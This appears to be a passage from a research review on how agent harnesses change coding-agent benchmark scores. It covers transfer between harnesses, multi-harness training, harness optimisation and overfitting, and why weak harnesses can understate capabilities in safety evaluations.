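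The argument from use also assumes that the harness won't change after training, but it often does. Developers keep revising their products, and customers connect their own databases and internal systems. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves customer-defined tools. To use these tools, a model has to read and follow an unfamiliar description, which Kim and colleagues' 7B model stopped doing after training in the plainest harness.

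The two aims conflict only if fitting a model to one harness makes it worse in others. Tang and colleagues' model got no worse in the harness it had started from, and Laguna's developers try to get both benefits by training on sessions from several harnesses before reinforcement learning in their own. Fitting helps people who use the model with that harness, but if it weakens the model elsewhere, a high score in the native harness would lead anyone who plans to use the model in a different one to expect too much.

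## Does a model lose ability when it is moved to another harness?

A model may score lower in a new harness because that harness is worse for every model, or because training taught the model habits that work only in the old one. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to run the same comparison on a version of the model without that training.

### Fine-tuned models and their starting points

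Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) made this comparison in *DCAS*, using four open models of 30 to 32 billion parameters that other teams had fine-tuned for coding. Two of the models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were fine-tuned on sessions recorded in OpenHands. The researchers ran all four, and the two general models they were fine-tuned from, on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. The table shows pass rates in percent, with each fine-tuned model's gain over its starting model in parentheses.

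| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
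| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

The fine-tuned Nebius model scores 49.7% in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, and every other fine-tuned model also does much worse in at least one harness. But outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models still beat their starting models in 11 of 12 cases. Most of them lost part of what they had gained from training, whereas Kim and colleagues' small household model did worse than before training when its tools changed.

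The OpenHands column is less reliable than the others. All its figures except the Qwen3-32B score come from other teams' reports, so the turn limits and software versions may differ.

The Orchard project ran a cleaner experiment, which Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. Its researchers fine-tuned one model on sessions from mini-swe-agent and another on sessions from OpenHands, then tested both models in both harnesses. The models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified in the harness they had trained in and 19.0% to 28.0% in the other. One harness being worse overall can't explain this gap, because each model did better in the harness it had trained in.

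### Unreadable calls, short windows and lost skill

SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode mostly because OpenCode's parser can't read the format the model uses for tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. The score is a poor measure of how well SWE-Lego repairs code, since the same model solved 37.6% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent.

SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code for a different reason, which had nothing to do with coding skill. Their developers had fine-tuned them for a context window of 32,768 tokens, while that version of Claude Code allows up to 32,000 tokens for each reply. If the server reserves space for the longest permitted reply, only 768 tokens remain for the instructions, the task and the history. Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context windows with a standard technique, and the table gives the scores after this fix.

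Some pairings of model and harness don't work at all. Thangarajah and colleagues also tried Codex, but left it out because the program stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a patch. Le and colleagues ran the model Seed-Coder-8B 1,000 times in OpenHands and 1,000 times in another harness, Qwen Code, and every attempt ended in a harness error. They recorded these pairings as unmeasurable rather than scoring them as zero.

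Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, offer a way to separate these failures from wrong answers. They count how often an attempt ends normally and hands over something the grader can use, whether or not it is correct. Let v be that share of attempts, and let q be the pass rate among them. If the other attempts earn nothing, then

pass rate = v × q

A fall in score from 50% to 20% could mean that v, the share of attempts that finished, dropped from 1 to 0.4 while q, the success rate among finished attempts, stayed at 0.5. It could also mean that every attempt finished but q dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. The first pattern suggests a problem with format, limits or stopping, and the second is better evidence of lost skill. The division isn't perfect, since an agent can also run out of turns because it is making no progress on the task. In tests of four general-purpose harnesses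 on six benchmarks, the harness in which a model finished most reliably wasn't always the one in which it solved the most tasks.

Nebius's 29-point fall in mini-swe-agent is the result in the table most likely to reflect lost skill, because Thangarajah and colleagues report no parsing or context-window problem for it. But its starting model also scored 11 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, so part of the fall probably comes from the harness being harder for small models in general.

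### Do untrained models vary less?

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the sensitivity to harnesses, because each starting model's scores vary less across harnesses than those of the models built on it. Qwen3-32B's scores span 21 points, compared with 28 to 44 for its three fine-tuned versions. Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores span 14 points, compared with 29 for Nebius, which is built on it.

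A weak model has fewer points to lose, though. Qwen3-32B never scores above 29%, so it couldn't fall by 44 points. As a share of its best score, it loses 72% in its worst harness, while SERA loses 51%, Nex-N1 69% and SWE-Lego 84%. SWE-Lego's figure is due to the parser. By this measure, fine-tuning didn't clearly make the Qwen3-32B family more sensitive to the harness. The result is similar in log-odds, where SERA varies less than its starting model and Nex-N1 only slightly more. Nebius varies more than its starting model on both measures.

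The gains in parentheses are a better test because they compare models within one harness. Nebius gained 24.5 points in OpenHands, where its training sessions came from, but only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego also trained on OpenHands sessions, yet it gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. Models trained on sessions from the same harness can therefore differ greatly in how much of their improvement carries over to another. Nex-N1 was trained on sessions in many formats, but it gained less than eight points in two of the harnesses.

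### Is planning what fails to carry over?

Thangarajah and colleagues infer that a model trained in one harness has the ability to work in the others, since Claude Code, OpenCode, mini-swe-agent and OpenHands all run a similar loop of acting and observing. They think the most plausible obstacle is unfamiliar planning conventions. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands mixes planning with action, and mini-swe-agent has no planning phase.

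A first check modestly supports this idea. When Nebius and Nex-N1 had to write a plan before starting, their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points. But Nex-N1 scored almost 25 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code, so planning closed very little of that gap.

The researchers then tested whether better plans helped another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, in Claude Code. It solved 42.8% of tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because this 15-point gain is larger than some of the losses between harnesses, the researchers argue that planning could account for those losses. However, the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the smaller model began, so a strong planner may well find the fault and describe the repair. The experiment shows that help from a stronger model is valuable, but it didn't compare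 harnesses.

In their last experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code sessions, each with a plan followed by the work. They then tested the model in three harnesses without asking it for a plan.

| Harness | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | +10.0 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | +1.6 |
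| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | +3.8 |

The model scored 54.6% with a newer release of Claude Code, so it hadn't merely memorised one version. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that it learned a planning skill that transfers. Some of it did, but the gains outside Claude Code were less than half as large, and the model's best harness changed from OpenCode to Claude Code. This looks like a milder form of the problem they set out to fix. They also acknowledge that they had no control group trained on sessions without plans, so ordinary practice on successful repairs could explain the gains.

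### A large model trained in many harnesses

DeepSeek (2026) tested its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model in six families of harness and found much smaller differences. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network, with only a fraction active for any one token. DeepSeek kept the settings and tasks the same, and ran each DeepSWE task eight times and each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task three times. The last column of the table shows whether DeepSeek names the harness in its account of the model's reinforcement learning.

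| Harness | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Named in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% | No |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% | Yes |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% | No |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% | Yes |

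The scores span 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench. Scores from four versions of Claude Code differed by only 1.4 and 1.1 points, respectively. DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well and don't depend on one harness's conventions.

The table shows that the model's scores don't collapse in any of these harnesses, but it is weaker evidence about *held-out* harnesses, meaning ones not used in a model's training. At most two of the eight configurations qualify. One of them, mini-SWE, resembles the Minimal mode of DeepSeek's own harness, since both offer a single shell tool. The other is Codex, which DeepSeek ran with adapted tool definitions. The model scored about seven points lower in Codex than in Minimal mode on both benchmarks. But it scored just as low on DeepSWE in OpenCode, which was used in its training, so unfamiliarity isn't a good explanation for the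 difference.

The order of the harnesses also depends on the tasks and the amount of reasoning. The Standard mode of DeepSeek's harness came third on DeepSWE but fell behind Claude Code and Pi on Terminal-Bench. The table uses the highest reasoning setting. At the lowest setting, Minimal mode came last among the three harnesses that DeepSeek compared on DeepSWE.

A difference of eight points is small compared with Nebius's 29-point drop, but it is enough to change the order of a leaderboard. DeepSeek's headline DeepSWE score of 74.2% comes from mini-SWE, the benchmark's official harness. That score puts the model 0.2 points above Claude Opus 5, while its score in Claude Code would have put it four points below.

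### Closed models outside their native harnesses

Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the starting versions of their models, so outsiders can't repeat Thangarajah and colleagues' comparison, but they can run a model in both its developer's harness and a neutral one. Arjmandi did this on 80 private tasks, with two runs per task, using LangGraph's deepagents as the neutral harness. For both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, overall scores in the two harnesses differed by only 1.25 points.

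Neither result shows that the harnesses are equivalent. The 95% interval for the native harness's lead runs from −10 to +7.5 points with Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 points with GPT-5.5. The tasks also weren't a random sample. Arjmandi included all 24 tasks on which the two native systems had disagreed in a screening run, so these made up 30% of the test, compared with 9% of the full collection.

The Opus average also combines the opposite results mentioned earlier. Opus did worse in Anthropic's harness on software projects but better on programming contests. When Arjmandi shuffled the labels "project" and "contest" among the tasks, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time. However, he chose the split after seeing the results, and the calculation doesn't account for that. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses, and its scores on the project tasks differed by less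 than two points.

How unfinished attempts are scored matters more than the overall difference between the harnesses. Each run had a 20-minute limit, and the grader scored whatever patch existed at the end. Opus reached the limit in 32 of its 160 runs in the neutral harness, compared with one in Anthropic's, and 11 of those 32 had produced a working patch. A design document from June said that runs that reached the limit would count as failures. Under that rule, the neutral harness's score would drop from 50% to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would lead by almost six points. A user who waits for the agent to finish would see something closer to this second result, though a longer limit might have let the neutral harness catch up.

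*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares newer models and finds larger gaps. The table shows how many of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Native (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |

Opus 5 solved 12 fewer tasks in Pi than in Claude Code, a loss of 19 points that is hard to explain by chance alone. GPT-6 Astra did better in Pi than in OpenAI's own harness. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes OpenHands or Pi, yet moving from OpenHands to Pi lowered Opus 5's score by 27 points and raised GPT-6 Astra's by 11. A model can therefore suit one outside harness much better than another, and a poor result in an unfamiliar harness doesn't prove that the model's developer trained it too narrowly. These totals don't separate unfinished attempts from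 wrong answers, so Pi might be stopping Opus 5 early or handling its replies badly.

On the two other benchmarks in the study, Claude Code beat the best alternative harness by 3.5 and 1.1 points, while Codex trailed its best alternative by 2.7 and 2.2. This comparison slightly favors the alternatives, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance.

Other tests also find no general native advantage. Liu and Han's scores for Opus 5.5 were nearly equal, even though the conditions favoured Claude Code, where the model didn't need the compatibility layer used for other developers' models. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which asks models to improve a harness, compared native harnesses with two shared ones. The native harness won 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-swe-agent. The result depended more on the task than on the developer. Native harnesses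 mostly did better when the task was to improve performance on GAIA, but all five models did worse in them than in mini-swe-agent on a web-research benchmark.

### Does training in several harnesses solve the problem?

Bai and colleagues found that models trained in 18 small harnesses scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher in Claude Code than models trained in one. In a larger evaluation, Le and colleagues found almost no benefit from training in several harnesses. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful sessions from four harnesses (Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent), then trained it with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of 5,543 attempts from the same four.

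They tested two ways of calculating rewards. The first compared each attempt only with others at the same task in the same harness, while the second compared it with attempts in all four harnesses. If every attempt succeeds in OpenHands and every attempt fails in Aider, the first method gives the model nothing to learn from. The second reinforces what the model did in OpenHands and discourages what it did in Aider, so it may teach habits that suit OpenHands.

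The two methods raised the fine-tuned model's score by 0.48 and 0.77 points across the four training harnesses, and changed it by −0.03 and +0.13 points in a simple held-out harness. After correction for multiple comparisons, the interval for the 0.77-point gain includes zero, and neither held-out change is distinguishable from zero. Scores differed far more between harnesses, averaging 2.14% in Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands.

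These results are weak evidence against training in many harnesses because the training barely improved the model. It averaged 5.55% before training, 5.70% after fine-tuning and at most 6.46% after reinforcement learning, so there was almost no gain in the training harnesses to carry over to others. The model's behaviour hardly changed either. Le and colleagues sorted its actions into types such as searching, editing and testing, and found that switching harnesses changed the mix at least 59 times as much as reinforcement learning did. They also didn't train a version in a single harness, so the experiment can't show what the variety of harnesses contributed.

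OpenForgeRL, a study that Le and colleagues summarise, compares training in one harness with training in three. On a test of personal-assistant tasks, a model trained only in the harness ZeroClaw improved by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, neither of which it had used in training. When the researchers added those two harnesses to the training, the gains rose to 9.5 and 20.3 points. Training in a harness clearly helped the model in that harness, but we can't tell from the larger gains how it would do in a fourth harness that it hadn't trained in.

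Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use extra harnesses more selectively in *Harness-S*. They first create variants of a base harness, DeepSeek Harness, each edited to prevent a particular kind of failure. The model trains in the base harness, but if all eight of its attempts at a task fail, software picks eight variants that seem suited to the task, and the model tries once in each. These attempts replace the failed ones in training. The main test uses only the base harness.

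With a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a test of work in everyday apps, ordinary reinforcement learning gave an average success rate of 49.0%. Retrying the failed tasks in the base harness raised it to 51.9%, and retrying them in variants of the harness raised it to 56.9%. With a variant's help during training, the model recovered a Venmo account by reading the emailed code, resetting the password and checking the login. After training, it did the same for an Amazon account in the base harness, while the model given ordinary training requested a code but left the password unchanged.

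The trained model also needed the variants much less. Before training, choosing the most suitable variant for each task raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts by 14.2 points. After training, choosing from the same pool added 0.8 points.

Harness-S also had the highest scores when the researchers moved the models to Claude Code and OpenClaw, even beating a model trained partly in Claude Code. But its scores there were all lower than in the base harness, so the method improved performance in all three harnesses without eliminating the drop caused by moving. The variants share the base harness's underlying software and interfaces, so training on them probably teaches a model more about solving tasks than about using unfamiliar tools.

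The same study offers some evidence that training in a second harness reduces performance in the first only slightly, if at all. When tested in DeepSeek Harness, models trained in both DeepSeek Harness and Claude Code had a success rate on AppWorld tasks, within three attempts, 2.7 points lower than models trained in DeepSeek Harness alone. They scored one point lower on a database benchmark and 1.3 points higher on coding.

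### Why the results differ

The models with the largest losses had between 30 and 32 billion parameters and had mostly learned by imitating recorded sessions. DeepSeek's model is far larger and was trained with reinforcement learning in many harnesses. We can't tell which of these differences matters most, because none of the studies measured the loss at several model sizes while keeping the training the same. Harness-S trained models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters by the same methods, but reports results in outside harnesses only for the smaller one. Training across many harnesses probably helps, given Bai and colleagues' controlled comparison, but Nex-N1 shows that recordings in many formats aren't always enough. Large models can lose ability too, if Opus 5's result in Pi reflects the model and not a faulty connection.

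The studies also differ in which harnesses they compare. Orchard compares each model's performance in the harness it trained in with its performance in one that was new to it, and reports losses of more than 25 points for both models. DeepSeek mostly compares harnesses that its model had already trained in. Arjmandi compares a native harness with a neutral one, without knowing whether the model had trained in either. Because the comparisons differ, his small average differences and Orchard's large ones can both be correct.

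A closed model may score the same in two harnesses for several reasons. It may have learned skills that work anywhere. It may be better practised in its native harness, while the neutral harness is better designed and makes up the difference. Its developer may also have trained it in the neutral harness or a very similar one. Anthropic says it trained Claude with particular shell and file-editing tools, so an outside harness that offers the same tools isn't entirely unfamiliar to the model. Outsiders can measure how much a score changes between harnesses, but they usually can't show that training caused the change, because they don't have a full list of the training harnesses or a copy of the model from before that training.

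## Can a harness be fitted to the benchmark?

Developers can leave a model unchanged and adjust its harness until the benchmark score rises, a practice called *harness optimisation*. Zhang and colleagues cite three such gains on Terminal-Bench as evidence that the harness can matter more than the model. In all three cases, the developers measured the gain on the same tasks they had used to adjust the harness, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

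### Reading failures and editing the harness

Engineers tune a harness by repeating the same steps. They run the agent on a set of tasks, read the records of failed attempts, and look for causes they could fix by changing the harness. They then edit a prompt, tool or check, run the tasks again, and keep the new version if it scores higher.

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, changed the harness of its own coding agent while keeping GPT-5.2-Codex as the model. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more tasks out of 89. Other software agents read records of its runs and suggested what had gone wrong, and a person could review the proposed changes.

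Most often, the agent had written a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. The engineers told it to test its work against the task description, and added a hook that reminded it to do so before finishing. They also gave it a map of the folders and the tools already installed at the start, and a warning when it kept editing the same file.

Some of the changes suit Terminal-Bench specifically. The harness warned the agent when time was running out, although Trivedy notes that ordinary programming rarely has strict time limits. The engineers also adjusted how much the model reasoned. The agent scored 53.9% at the highest setting, because many attempts ran out of time, and 63.6% at the next setting down. The final version used the highest setting for planning and checking, and the lower one for the work in between. With a limit of eight hours, as in Terminal-Bench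 4.0, a different setting might have been best.

### Letting agents run the loop

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, automated the whole procedure. They started from a harness with only a command line and used GPT-5.4 in three roles. One agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second wrote a report on why the first had succeeded or failed at each task. A third edited the harness's prompts, tools, hooks and long-term notes, but could not change the grader, the model or its reasoning setting.

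For each edit, the third agent had to predict which tasks would start passing and which might start failing. After the next round, the software compared the predictions with the results and undid edits that hadn't worked. Ten rounds took about 32 hours. The best version scored 77.0%, compared with 69.7% for the starting harness and 71.9% for Codex.

A weakness of the method is that the agent was worse at predicting what an edit would break than what it would fix. About 34% of the fixes it predicted occurred, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. But only 12% of the tasks it flagged as at risk got worse, compared with 5.6% for random guesses.

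In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the editing agent and gave it the code, scores and full records of every earlier version. Their Terminal-Bench search began with two public harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6 as the tested model, the new harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, against 33.7%.

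Lee and colleagues searched for harnesses and tested them on the same 89 tasks. They treat this as a discovery problem, where the aim is to find a harness that does well on one hard public benchmark, and argue that setting tasks aside would have weakened the search. They also checked the new harnesses for details copied from particular tasks, both by hand and with text searches. These checks would catch a copied file name but could miss a general-sounding rule that helps on only one task.

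### The best of twenty equal harnesses

Even useless edits can appear to raise a score if developers try enough of them. Suppose that 20 harnesses are equally good, with a true average score of μ, and that reruns vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each harness runs once, the expected score of the best one is

μ + 1.87 × 2 ≈ μ + 3.7

The constant 1.87 is the average value of the largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly with the number of harnesses tried, so the best of 10 would look 3.1 points better than average and the best of 60 would look 4.6 points better.

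A standard deviation of two points is realistic for Terminal-Bench. If rerunning a task changes its outcome 13% of the time, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, a score based on two attempts at each of 89 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Lin and colleagues kept the best of ten rounds, so luck alone could have produced a gain of about three points, though it is unlikely to explain the full 7.3-point gain. Meta-Harness's lead of 1.7 points over Terminus-KIRA is small enough to be noise even without such selection.

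Developers can remove the effect by choosing the winner first and then running it on tasks that weren't used in the search. The luck that made it win doesn't carry over to the new run, so its expected lead over an equally good harness is zero. The starting harness has to attempt the new tasks too, in case they are easier or harder than the old ones. Rerunning the winner on the old tasks would also remove the luck, but the harness would still benefit from any advice it had acquired about those tasks. New tasks remove both advantages, as long as nobody tests several finalists on them and reports only the best.

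*HarnessOpt-Bench* enforces this separation. An agent improving a harness can read full records from one set of tasks but gets only a total score on a second. It never sees the third set, which provides the final result. In 115 of 162 runs, the submitted harness's score on the third set was lower than the best score seen on the second. If the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, we would expect this in about half of the runs. The third set may have been harder, but the best score during the search was still a poor guide to the final one.

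### Telling one kind of gain from another

One run in HarnessOpt-Bench shows how a single harness can combine different kinds of improvement. Claude Opus 5 was improving a harness for OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the tested model. One edit warned the agent to finish before it ran out of turns, which could help almost any model on almost any task. Another recovered tool calls that the model had written into its ordinary text, which helps only with models that make this mistake. A third added a cheat sheet about tables in the benchmark's documents, which is useless elsewhere. Claude also had the harness combine answers from up to six parallel attempts, so some of any gain would come from extra computation.

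As a rough approximation, the gain measured during a search is a sum:

measured gain = general improvement + fit to the model + fit to the tasks + luck

The terms aren't fully independent, because a general improvement may help a weak model more than a strong one. But different tests of the finished harness remove different terms.

| Test of the finished harness | What the gain can still include |
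|---|---|
| Same model, same tasks, new run | General improvement, fit to the model, fit to the tasks |
| New model, same tasks | General improvement, fit to the tasks |
| Same model, new tasks | General improvement, fit to the model |
| New model, new tasks | General improvement |

"New tasks" can mean unused tasks from the same benchmark or, for a stricter test, tasks from a different one. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses both. Its search uses 60 tasks from each of five benchmarks, and its tests use other tasks from those five and tasks from five benchmarks not used in the search.

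A harness is most extremely fitted to a set of tasks when it contains some of the test. According to its page *TAU-bench Airline*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed its results for τ-bench's few-shot strategy in December 2025 because the file of worked examples included some from the test set. Every model in that harness received the same file, so testing on new tasks would have removed the advantage, but testing more models would not.

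Training a model for a benchmark creates a similar problem. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested models that other teams had fine-tuned on recorded SWE-bench-style repairs. They gave the models new tasks from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, but each task was to write, complete or repair a single function. The fine-tuned models did little or no better than the models they were built from. The models ran without an agent harness, however, so the test would have missed gains in skills such as searching through a project.

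### Do the gains carry over?

Lin and colleagues ran their finished harness with models from three other families. On the same 89 tasks, it added 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen-3.6-Plus and 5.1 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Selection doesn't inflate these gains, because this time they weren't choosing the best of several versions. The results are good evidence that the harness isn't fitted only to GPT-5.4.

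GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points at its medium and highest reasoning settings, compared with 7.3 at the high setting used in the search. Lin and colleagues attribute this to time and step limits that suited the high setting. Some of the 7.3-point gain may also be luck.

None of these results rules out the possibility that the harness is fitted to Terminal-Bench's tasks. To check this, Lin and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where it raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, while using 12% fewer tokens. They conclude that the harness captures general engineering experience. The token saving gives this some support, but a gain of two tasks could easily be chance. Gains are also hard to show on SWE-bench Verified because its faulty tests limit how far a score can rise above 75%.

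In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on tasks from Terminal-Bench itself that the search had not used. They first switched off the part that collects ideas from public harnesses. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the best version, and the remaining 34 for the final test. The average pass rate across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini was 63.2% both before and after the search.

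They interpret this as severe overfitting, but their numbers don't support so strong a claim. When the search and the test used the same 89 tasks, the average gain was only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. The 34-task test is also imprecise. At the same 13% flip rate, the change in the three-model average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the harness could have improved by several points without the test showing it.

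In their comparison, simply retrying tasks also solved more of them than optimising the harness did. With access to the tests and five rounds, an agent that kept revising its own solutions solved 87.1% of tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for harness optimisation in the same number of rounds. Without access to the tests, letting the model choose the best of five attempts gave 72.3%, while harness optimisation gave 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% of the unchanged harness. A developer who only needs to solve one fixed set of tasks would therefore do better to retry them, and optimising the harness is worthwhile only if it also helps on later tasks.

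Lee and colleagues did find gains on unseen tasks in simpler kinds of work. For text classification, their search produced a harness that beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points on unseen examples from the three datasets used in the search, and by 2.9 points on nine other datasets. For mathematics, it produced a harness that finds similar solved problems and shows them to the model. On 200 unseen olympiad-level problems, this added 4.7 points over showing no examples, averaged over five models, four of which had played no part in the search. The gain over choosing examples by ordinary keyword search was only 1.3 points.

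In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Meta-Harness to coding, and the gain didn't carry over to a second benchmark. They used it to improve mini-swe-agent on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, then tested the result on DeepSWE, which draws on entirely different projects. The new harness scored 2.0 points higher on the tasks used in the search but 4.1 points lower on DeepSWE. The loss may be partly noise, since a similar comparison in the same study had a 95% interval extending more than five points in each direction.

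### Improving a harness that already works well

How much a search can gain depends heavily on the harness it starts from. HarnessOpt-Bench measures each gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. On Terminal-Bench, the average gain was 0.31 when the agents started from a harness that solved nothing, 0.13 from a simple loop that scored 24%, and 0.02 from a version of OpenCode that scored 38%. Gains declined in the same way on GAIA.

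Optimising a weak harness doesn't always make it perform as well as a good existing one. The table compares the best average result from the 15 optimising setups in HarnessOpt-Bench with the result from the best of five ready-made harnesses. The optimised result is calculated from the gains the paper reports.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | After optimisation | Best ready-made harness |
|---|---|---|---|
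| OfficeQA | 34% | 78% | 73% (mini-swe-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 76% | 70% (mini-swe-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 45% | 61% (OpenCode) |
| GAIA | 0% | 45% | 51% (OpenHands) |

Xia and colleagues cite this benchmark to show that an optimised simple harness can still trail OpenCode. It did on Terminal-Bench, but on the two document-research benchmarks the optimised harnesses beat every ready-made one. The ready-made harnesses were general tools that nobody had adapted to those documents. The optimised harnesses also kept only part of their gains when they ran with other models, so some of the improvement was specific to the model used during optimisation.

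A strong agent is hard to improve partly because it has more successes to lose. Let p be its pass rate, r the share of its failures that a new harness fixes and q the share of its successes that the new harness breaks. Xia and colleagues write the change in score as

(1 − p)r − pq

If the old harness passes 50% of attempts, a new one that fixes half the failures raises the pass rate as long as it breaks fewer than half the successes. If the old harness passes 90%, the new one has to break fewer than about 5.6% of the successes. In the test of Meta-Harness on DeepSWE, the new harness fixed 12.7% of all attempts and broke 16.8%. Some of these results would also have changed in a rerun of the old harness, so the net loss of 4.1 percentage points is more informative than either figure.

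TransHarness tries to reduce the damage by intervening less often. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then writes a piece of advice and a rule for when to give it. Software tests the rule on recordings from other tasks and rejects advice that would appear in almost all of them. A separate check rejects advice that depends on details of the original task. One piece of advice was originally to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing agent narrowed this to failures that the agent's own change had caused.

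Xia and colleagues built this advice from SWE-Bench Pro and tested it on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models in both simple harnesses and the developers' own. The score rose in all 12 comparisons, by 3.5 points on average. Four of the comparisons have published intervals, all of which include zero, but 12 gains out of 12 would be unlikely if the advice did nothing. Xia and colleagues also compared variants of their method on DeepSWE, so the method itself may be slightly fitted to that benchmark.

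The number of source tasks also seemed to matter. Advice built from 25 or 50 tasks lowered the DeepSWE score by two to three points, while advice from 75 or 100 tasks raised it by one to three. This may help explain why Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no gain after a search on 45 tasks, though the methods differ and all these changes are small.

### When fitting to the task is the aim

Fitting a harness to a task is legitimate if the agent could do the same in ordinary use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents change their harness by writing new tools and notes while they played the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar rules players have to work out. The agents got feedback only from the games. With Claude Opus 4.8, they scored an average of 77.5 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for an agent with the same budget of moves but a fixed harness. The higher score applies to an agent that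 can rewrite its harness as it plays, and the harness it ends up with may be useless in another game.

A company that processes one kind of document every day can also benefit from a narrow harness. The harness has to work on next month's documents, but not on other kinds. The company can check this by keeping some recent documents out of the search and running both the old and new harnesses on them.

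## Can a weak harness hide dangerous capabilities or distort forecasts?

A company can test its harness on the work it expects to do, but people who test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, need to know what it could do for someone with more skill, money or patience than they have. *Elicitation* means drawing out the most a model can do. It includes writing prompts, choosing tools and a harness, allowing more computation and sometimes training the model further.

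If a weak harness lowers every model's score by 20 points, their ranking on a leaderboard stays the same. But a safety decision usually depends on whether a model reaches some absolute level, so the same 20-point drop could make a dangerous model look harmless.

### Why a low score can't rule out a capability

Let S(h) be a model's pass rate in harness h, and let C be the highest pass rate that any harness within an attacker's means could produce. Apart from luck and grading errors, a tester who tries n harnesses learns only that

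C ≥ max[S(h₁), …, S(hₙ)]

Trying another harness can raise this figure or leave it unchanged, but it can't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. A high score therefore shows that the model has an ability, while a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right harness. To infer an upper limit from a finite number of attempts, the tester must make assumptions about untried harnesses.

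If ten teams each build a harness and an equally skilled eleventh team builds another, the eleventh has a one in 11 chance of getting the best score. We can't infer from this how much it might win by, and the odds no longer hold if the eleventh team can study the other ten harnesses or wait a year for better tools.

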